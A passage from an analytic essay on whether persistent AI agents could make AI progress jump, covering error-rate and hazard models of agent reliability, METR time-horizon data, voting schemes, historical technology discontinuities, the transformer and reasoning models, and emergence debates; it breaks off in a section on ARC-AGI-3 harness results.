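steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. On a test of single steps, this improvement would raise the score from 99% to 99.9% and hardly anyone would notice, but the runs are ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. Run length can keep doubling at a steady rate while the gains in accuracy get smaller and smaller.

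Steady gains in reliability can take a job of fixed length from failing to succeeding, but they produce no critical point, because run length becomes infinite only when the error rate reaches zero. At an error rate of 1% per step, an agent finishes a 1,000-step job 0.004% of the time. At 0.1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.01% it succeeds 90% of the time. For a long job of any length, the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 22 to raise the success rate from 10% to 90%. If error rates halved every four months, that would take a year and a half. A longer job becomes feasible later, but its transition is no sharper, whereas physical phase transitions get sharper as the system gets larger.

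Now suppose the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm. The error rate that matters is then $p(1-r)$, and half of all runs survive for

$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{p(1-r)}$$

steps. If $p$ is 1%, that is 139 steps when the agent repairs half its errors, 693 when it repairs 90% and 6,931 when it repairs 99%. Length grows steeply towards the end but still smoothly. Better repair could produce a trend break, however. If $p$ halves every eight months, run length doubles every eight months. If the unrepaired share starts to halve at the same pace, run length doubles every four.

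### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the version without repair to METR's data. Nobody knows how many steps a real task has, so he used the number of minutes a skilled person would need, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of them. An agent with a 50% time horizon of $h$ then succeeds at a task of length $t$ with probability

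$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that the curve this rule produces fitted about as well as METR's, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He thought the fit suggested that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

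The model also implies that jobs needing different levels of reliability would become worth delegating years apart. An agent's 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, as METR had reported, agents would manage a given length of task with 99% reliability about four years after they managed it half the time.

Ord's model predicts that the ratio of an agent's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon should be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. From that 80% horizon, the model would predict a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes. This is just below METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon, which runs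 from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026).

This is weaker evidence against Ord than it looks, because METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It fits the curve $1/(1+(t/h)^k)$ to all of a model's results, and the 80% horizon follows as

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/k}$$

If a model succeeds at a few more of the longest tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter. That raises the 50% horizon and can lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does just as well on short tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes could change the result a lot. METR (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the fitting method lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's fell by the full 20% and its 80% horizon didn't change, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would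 still be only 0.12.

Statisticians also disagree about the 80% horizon. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) uses a statistical model that accounts for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length. For an AI model that a METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's newer figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built another statistical model of this kind and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

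Ord gave up the constant failure rate anyway, because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$$

Here $s$ sets the timescale, and $\kappa$ describes how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The risk falls if $\kappa$ is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. These results convinced Ord that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). A $\kappa$ of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is closer to the figure for Opus 4.5.

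A falling risk of failure would be good news for persistent agents, since one that had already worked for a day would be less likely to fail in the next hour than one that had just started. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the average risk fall. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 5%. In the first minute, the average risk is 3%. After an hour, nearly all the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, and the average risk is 1.3%, although no task became safer. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

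In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's type can rule out a rising risk, however good the data. We can learn more from repeated runs of the same task. If the risk per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. If the risk falls, the second hour of the long task is safer than the first, so the agent is more likely to succeed once at the long task than twice at the short one.

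Zhao made this comparison with METR's records of individual runs and found no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. In the newer data, nine of ten strong models showed a rising risk when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had measured how long humans take. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute, and METR hasn't run the same task at several lengths, which would test this.

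So Ord's original model is a reasonable first approximation, and we don't know in which direction it is wrong. This uncertainty matters most at high reliability. Ord notes that Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR's note says that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

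### When errors cause more errors

The formulas so far treat errors as independent, but an agent that writes down something false may later act on it. Suppose each error causes $b$ further errors on average, each of those causes $b$ more, and so on. The expected total from one original error is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}$$

if $b$ is below 1. That is 2 errors when $b$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If $b$ is above 1, the sum has no limit and a single mistake can run away. This is a toy model. It treats all errors as alike, and in a real agent $b$ would vary from task to task. But it does have a critical point that a system could cross as it improved or got worse.

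Just above the critical point, most errors still die out. In the simplest version of the model, only about 18% of errors set off a cascade that never ends when $b$ is 1.1. But a long run contains many errors, and after 20 that were not caused by earlier ones, the chance that at least one has set off such a cascade is 98%. For long runs, the change at $b = 1$ is therefore abrupt, because every cascade ends below that point but almost every run is eventually lost above it.

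Persistence could make a difference here, though not necessarily a good one. How long an agent keeps a false note could determine whether such notes multiply, just as the length of its memory could determine whether a text spreads between agents. A model that works well with a short memory would slowly fill its files with false notes if it had a long one. A better model that detected false notes sooner could bring $b$ back below 1, and running an agent for months might then become practical quite suddenly.

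Sinha and colleagues tested whether models' errors cause more errors. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All except the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

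To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, and larger models were no more resistant. Errors made further errors more likely, so $b$ was above zero, although the study didn't estimate whether it was close to 1.

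The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning. Deleting old turns from the history also helped the ordinary models. A persistent agent can't ignore or delete its history so easily, because it keeps notes in order to refer back to them.

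The same study measured how many additions models could do correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's roughly fivefold lead over Claude 4 Sonnet would require an accuracy of only 99.99% per step, compared with 99.95%. These models are more than a year old, so the comparison is more useful for illustrating the formula than for ranking them.

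### A threshold at one half

An agent can also reduce errors by doing each step several times and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

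Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. The input contained the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The program collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often meant the model was confused. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

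Suppose each vote is wrong with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. A lead of $v$ votes then picks the wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^v}$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong answer at any one step is about one in a billion. The required lead grows slowly as jobs get longer. At an error rate of 1%, a 90% chance of a flawless run takes a lead of two votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and five for a billion.

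The formula has a critical point at $p = 0.5$. If the final answer requires a lead of 100 votes, it is right 98% of the time when the model is right 51% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the model is right 49% of the time. A larger required lead makes the change more abrupt. A model that improves steadily will cross this point at some moment, and a harness that uses voting can then turn a small gain in the model's accuracy into a large gain in the accuracy of the final answer.

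But each kind of step has its own critical point, just as each job has its own break-even point for delegation, so passing one needn't make the total amount of work jump. A model may be far past the critical point for moving disks and well short of it for spotting void contract clauses. Voting also helps only if the copies make different mistakes. If every copy overlooks a void clause, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times, but in the full run one move took 18 rounds of voting.

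*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) relates the voting system to coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels. In that theory, enough checking at each step can reduce errors to almost zero. The paper doesn't extend its results to agents that debate each other in ordinary language, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

The Hanoi result is surprising for people who think continuous operation is the key. The system kept its state for over a million steps, but each call received no history beyond the previous move. It succeeded by making each step as much like a separate request as possible. It also had advantages that a contract agent lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and a few lines of text described everything that mattered about the past.

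### When there is too much to keep track of

Most jobs have a more complex state than a stack of disks. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested how an agent performs as it has more to keep track of. In their main experiment, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a simulated world. They varied the number of rooms, containers and items from 5 to 40, and the number of preconditions for each subgoal from 1 to 6. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 100 times at each of 16 combinations, with a limit of 40 steps per run.

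The agent always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. A finer scan showed that success dropped at about 14. Because the researchers could get the true state of the world from the simulator, they could also see what went wrong first. In 78% of the failed runs they analysed near the drop, the agent's written record of the world became unreliable before the agent tried an impossible action, usually about two steps before. Two other simulated worlds gave similar results.

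This fall is steeper than simple accumulation of errors would produce. If errors grew in proportion to the number of things to track, an agent that succeeded 97% of the time with 5 things would succeed 89% of the time with 20. Errors grew faster than that, perhaps because one wrong entry in the record spoils others. The limit of 40 steps may also have lowered success more in larger puzzles.

Song and Cai compare the drop to boiling, but by "phase transition" they mean only a sharp change across the values they tested, not a transition in the full physical sense. They chose this world for the main experiment because a pilot there had shown a drop of at least 20 percentage points, so it isn't a fair sample of what agents do. They write that stronger models reach the boundary later, but the critical size was about 16 for GPT-4o and about 19 for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

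The control parameter in this experiment is task complexity, so the result doesn't show that AI progress jumps. It does suggest how persistent agents could fail. An agent that takes on more contracts every month has more to keep track of, and it could go from dependable to useless without any change in its model or harness. Better storage might prevent that, because an agent that can look up contracts in a database doesn't have to keep them all in its context window.

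### Tasks of any length

The strongest claim about steady gains is that they will eventually stop being steady. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People can do tasks of almost any length if they have enough time.
2. An AI that was at least as good as people at every length would therefore have no finite time horizon.
3. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite.
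4. Therefore, if AI reaches that level, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

METR's note calls this a good argument, but the argument depends on comparing AI with people, not on a fixed success rate. Even the skilled people in METR's original study finished only about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. They did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, with over 20% success at 12 hours. Ord says a constant failure rate would give 6.25%, but his own rule of squaring the success rate for each doubling gives 0.4%.

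Under the formula for repair, if the share of errors that agents repair rose from 50% by ten percentage points a year, it would reach 100% after five years and run length would become infinite. If the *unrepaired* share halved every year instead, run length would double every year but stay finite. The argument therefore depends on whether agents can eventually repair every error. Some errors, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted, may not show up in any check the agent can run.

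The blogger titotal criticised the AI Futures forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One version of that forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take

$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40$$

months. Titotal objected that the infinite horizon comes from this assumption and not from the data, and that agents' actual horizons hardly affect the date. The numbers bear this out. On this assumption, an agent with a one-hour horizon reaches tasks of a working month (167 hours) after 22 months, and one with a one-minute horizon gets there after 30. With a constant doubling time of four months, the second agent would be two years behind the first instead of eight months.

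A defender can answer that the assumption might still be true, and that assuming constant doubling also needs a justification. The data do little to settle the question. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's newer results, and all four fitted about equally well. Horizons reach 125 years in 2032 on the exponential curve, and in late 2029 on one of the faster curves. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and fitting it to the data barely moved that date from his starting assumption. According to METR's note, changing only the number that sets how quickly doublings speed up can move the AI Futures model's forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

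Longer tasks would help decide between these curves, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of them.

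## Did earlier architectural shifts produce jumps?

AI agents are too new for their record to settle whether their progress will jump, but technology in general has a much longer record. If new designs have often put a technology decades ahead of its trend, it is more plausible that continuous operation will do the same for AI.

### Jumps in the history of technology

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each invention, the researchers chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical data on it. They then decided what trend the earlier data followed, usually a straight line or exponential growth, and calculated how long that trend would have taken to reach the new value.

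Suppose a measure grows by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the invention came 95 years early. For a straight-line trend with yearly growth $r$, the size of the jump in years is

$$s = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{old}}}{r} - \Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between the two records.

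*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century where the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to stand out: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures. On average, these very large jumps contributed 14% of a trend's total progress.

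These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends they suspected of having one. AI Impacts calls the result a "loose upper bound". But the data for some trends covered only a short period, so the researchers may have missed jumps in those.

The size of a jump also depends heavily on which trend and which measure are chosen. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if we assume ships had been growing exponentially. But the warships AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than that, and the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years on a curve that fits them better. The first telegraph cable put short messages 2,085 years ahead of their trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight but not clearly cheaper for the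 same explosive power.

Jumps were most common on measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A jump from continuous operation would therefore be less surprising on a narrow measure, such as the longest time an agent has run unattended, than on the total value of agents' work.

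Transatlantic flight suggests how steady progress could produce a jump in what agents do. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 mph in 1903, roughly the speed the fastest liners reached in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of them if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes had that range, in 1919, they had also become much faster, and the first to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner.

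Similarly, agents could get cheaper every year without reducing the lowest recorded cost of a month-long project, because none could complete one. The first agent to complete one would then reduce that cost by a large amount at once. Such a jump needn't come as a surprise. Grace points out that anyone following the speed and range of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that missiles would suddenly cut the time needed to attack another continent.

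Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change of pace. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the high-temperature superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Gaps in the data may explain some of the overlap, because a trend that gets steeper between two records will make the second look like a jump.

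AI Impacts studied two trends in AI and found no jump to ten years ahead of the trend in either. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of data. The best chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and the one result that stands out was four years ahead of the trend.

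But ten years is a very high bar for a field that moves this fast, and a shift in AI could matter enormously without coming close to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, ten years of progress would multiply a time horizon by more than 140,000, taking an agent from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 70 working years.

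### The transformer

The biggest architectural shift in language models was away from a design that keeps a running state. Before the transformer arrived in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary of what they have read. A transformer can instead look directly at every earlier token.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and transformers, with at most 29 million weights, and compared how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly low standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that at 2017 training budgets, the LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much.

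The gap grows because a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computation used to train it, and it falls faster for transformers. If the part of the error that training can remove shrinks as $C^{-a}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-b}$ for transformers, with $b$ larger than $a$, then the saving is proportional to

$$C^{\,1-a/b}$$

where $C$ is the computation the LSTM uses. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, as training budgets grew about fourfold a year, the advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grew by about 63% a year. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore roughly doubles the advantage.

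Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, the researchers estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early form of transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. All the improvements they considered between 2012 and 2023 together reduce it by a factor of 3,360. Because these gains multiply, they are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer contributes 72% of the total. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements together contribute only 2.6. Most of the improvements the researchers tested were worth less than a factor of two each.

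The transformer's 77-fold efficiency gain equals about three years of growth in training budgets. It looks much larger when compared with other improvements in algorithms, which came to about 9.5-fold over the 11 years. At that pace, a 77-fold gain would have taken 21 years. The 21-year figure suits a claim about how often researchers find better designs, while the three-year figure is closer to what users would have noticed.

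The transformer's effect was partly a jump and partly a trend break that lasted for years. Only part of its benefit came in 2017. The rest came as companies spent more on training, because every increase in computation widened the transformer's lead.

These numbers are quite uncertain. The 2023 figure extrapolates from tiny models to compute budgets many thousands of times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Their main conclusion held when they made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller. An earlier estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times their total. The difference might come from better data or from many small innovations they didn't test.

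Early tests of persistence could be badly misleading if its benefit grows with the quality of the model, as the transformer's did with computation. AutoGPT's loop hardly improved GPT-4's results, but the same loop might help a better model more. Gundlach and colleagues mention that improvements to agents' harnesses could depend on scale in this way, though they didn't study any. To find out, researchers would need to compare several generations of models with and without persistence, since a comparison on one model can't show whether the benefit is growing.

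### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are a more recent shift. They are a useful comparison because they change how a model answers a request without requiring it to persist between requests. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

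The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the table that Epoch AI published with an analysis of the index, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and o1-preview 135.2. Whether that was a jump depends on which earlier models define the trend:

| Trend through | Points a year | Expected in September 2024 | Lead of o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
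| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024, 130.0) | 3.3 | 130.8 | 4.5 points, or 16 months |
| GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024, 132.3) | 5.5 | 134.0 | 1.3 points, or 3 months |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022, 118.6) and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2 | 134.2 | 1.0 point, or 2 months |

The first row shows a fairly large jump, but the other rows describe the frontier better because Gemini 1.5 Pro was already ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this table when Sonnet came out. Part of the apparent jump also comes from starting with GPT-4. It stayed at the top for roughly a year, longer than any model since, so a trend that starts there includes a year in which the best score didn't rise.

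Measurement error could account for the remaining lead. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for o1-preview (129.7 to 139.7) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (125.2 to 134.0) overlap. In a later table, Epoch also raised the score of o4-mini, another reasoning model, by 1.6 points, which is more than the lead in either of the last two rows. So o1-preview may have been slightly ahead of the trend, or not ahead at all.

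The change of pace is much clearer. The index rose by nearly 15 points from o1-preview to GPT-5, released 11 months later. In the later table, it rises another 11 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. Both are rates of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Seven extra points a year add up to 14 points after two years, three times the largest jump in the table.

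It is less clear that reasoning models caused this. Epoch AI's best estimate puts the change in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored well that May, also isn't a reasoning model. However, the exact month may not mean much. Epoch notes that its method looks for a single turning point, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI progress, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that becomes infinite. It then tested how well each curve, fitted only to earlier data, predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best overall choice was one line for the ordinary models and a separate one for the reasoning models. The reasoning models' line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

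The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused on this kind of task in reinforcement learning. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

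Even if these data showed a clear break, we couldn't attribute it to reasoning alone, because over the same few months developers also began to use more computation when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning in training. A future jump or break around the launch of persistent agents would be just as hard to interpret if better models appeared at the same time.

The index also has no natural unit. Epoch fixes its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and a statistical model's assumptions determine the spacing between other scores. With a different spacing, the change of pace in 2024 could look larger or smaller, much as a different curve removed most of the *Great Eastern*'s lead.

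### METR's time horizons

Time horizons avoid this problem because they are measured in minutes and hours of human work. Their growth also sped up, but estimates of how much vary widely. Epoch found that it became 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days. Over a year, horizons grow 3.3-fold if they double every seven months, 5.3-fold if they double every five, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

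Older models are of little use for measuring the change precisely. When METR introduced its current set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, among others, because running them would have required substantial changes to the harness. Anyone comparing the pace before and after 2023 therefore has to combine results from two sets of tasks.

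The recent end of the series has a worse problem, because METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. METR added this warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, when it also added the latest entry, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task, METR can't tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. The series therefore becomes unreliable just as the persistent consumer products arrive, since Google first showed Gemini Spark that same month.

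According to Globaia, METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 and estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. If that is right, it could be another trend break. But the estimate covers only one company and relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR also reportedly warned that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

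### Can a jump come from the way we measure?

Average performance across many tasks can rise steadily while individual abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes many such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so researchers could not predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores rose sharply.

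In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sharp rise often comes from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens and all must be correct, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% accuracy per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The same arithmetic applies to long runs in which any error is fatal.

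To test the idea, the researchers took arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models and counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. On this measure, performance improved smoothly as models got larger. With more test questions, they also found that smaller models were sometimes right, even if they scored zero on a short test. They then looked at the abilities that others had reported as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give no partial credit.

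Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual gains look sudden, so the dispute is narrower than it sounds. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in a score needn't reflect a sudden change in the model, but not that the rise is unimportant. Getting most digits of an account number right doesn't help if one wrong digit sends the payment to the wrong account. Even when the underlying improvement looks smooth in hindsight, it may have been little help in predicting when the useful ability would arrive.

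In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single task can therefore go from impossible to routine while the average success rate rises gradually.

Later work complicates both sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models many times at each size, from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models fell into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that didn't. The chance of learning it rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. The jump in an individual model would be real, not just an effect of harsh scoring.

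In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that the debate uses the wrong definition of emergence. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system with many parts has a new level of organisation, which a few large-scale quantities can describe. For instance, we can predict how water flows from its density, pressure and velocity, without following each molecule. By that standard, a jump in a test score isn't enough to show emergence, and a smooth curve doesn't rule it out, because neither reveals whether anything inside the model has been reorganised.

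A jump in the number of jobs that persistent agents complete could therefore come from harsh scoring alone. Researchers could check by also recording how far each failed job got and how many errors it contained. To show emergence in the stricter sense, they would have to predict an agent's behaviour over months from a few quantities, such as how fast it adds and removes false notes, without a record of every model call.

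### Are new paradigms already part of the trend?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to people who think human-level AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argues that another paradigm could easily come soon, because AI has already had several, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024.

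He estimates the date with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If it is $a$ years since the last advance of a certain size, one simple version of the rule gives the chance of waiting at least another $t$ years as

$$\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The chance of an arrival is 25% by $t = a/3$ and 50% by $t = a$. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there would be a 25% chance of something equally important within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a 25% chance of an advance of that size within about five years.

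Alexander also thinks a new paradigm would mostly keep existing progress going. He says that in the past, new paradigms let AI keep improving with scale after the old approach stopped benefiting from it. AI companies, he argues, have little reason to risk a new approach while the current one still works. Once it stalls, they will try the ideas they already have until one works, and progress will resume where it left off. He therefore expects the existing trend to be the best forecast even if language models are not enough. This resembles Christiano's argument that incentives lead people to fill gaps in progress.

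On this view, continuous operation would be another entry in the list, and we should expect it to keep AI on its trend rather than lift AI above it. Reasoning models fit this view only in part. They caused little or no jump, but the pace of progress roughly doubled around the time they arrived. New paradigms can therefore arrive regularly and still change the trend.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised another objection, based on work by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes argues that more training of the current kind can't turn a model trained to imitate people into a true continual learner. A new system that had to learn differently from the beginning wouldn't start where language models stopped, so it could be worse than them for years, improve faster and then overtake them, as aeroplanes overtook ships. Another commenter replied that companies already train models in ways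 that go beyond imitation, and that the lack of continual learning may be a matter of cost.

The best objection, I think, comes from a part of Alexander's own argument.

He notes that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because companies first had to scale up, which they have now done. A company could therefore give a new design enormous computation almost immediately. But that would make a jump more likely. The transformer's advantage grew over several years because training budgets did. If researchers had discovered it in 2023, companies could have had the 352-fold saving almost at once, whereas companies in 2017 got a 77-fold saving. The later researchers find a design that benefits from scale in the same way, the larger the jump it would cause.

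Developers have already tried continuous operation with each new generation of models since GPT-4 by running them in open-ended loops, so any benefit that grows with model quality could have appeared gradually.

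## What changes when the same model is given persistence?

Researchers can separate the effect of persistence from the effect of a better model by running the same model with and without it. The most visible comparisons use ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent sees a grid of coloured squares and has to learn by acting what the pieces do and how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median person who completed that level, so an agent that forgets a rule and has to rediscover it loses points even if it still wins.

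### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model writes notes during a game, and the harness carries forward whatever the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, keeps the private reasoning that the model produces before each move, and compacts long conversations.

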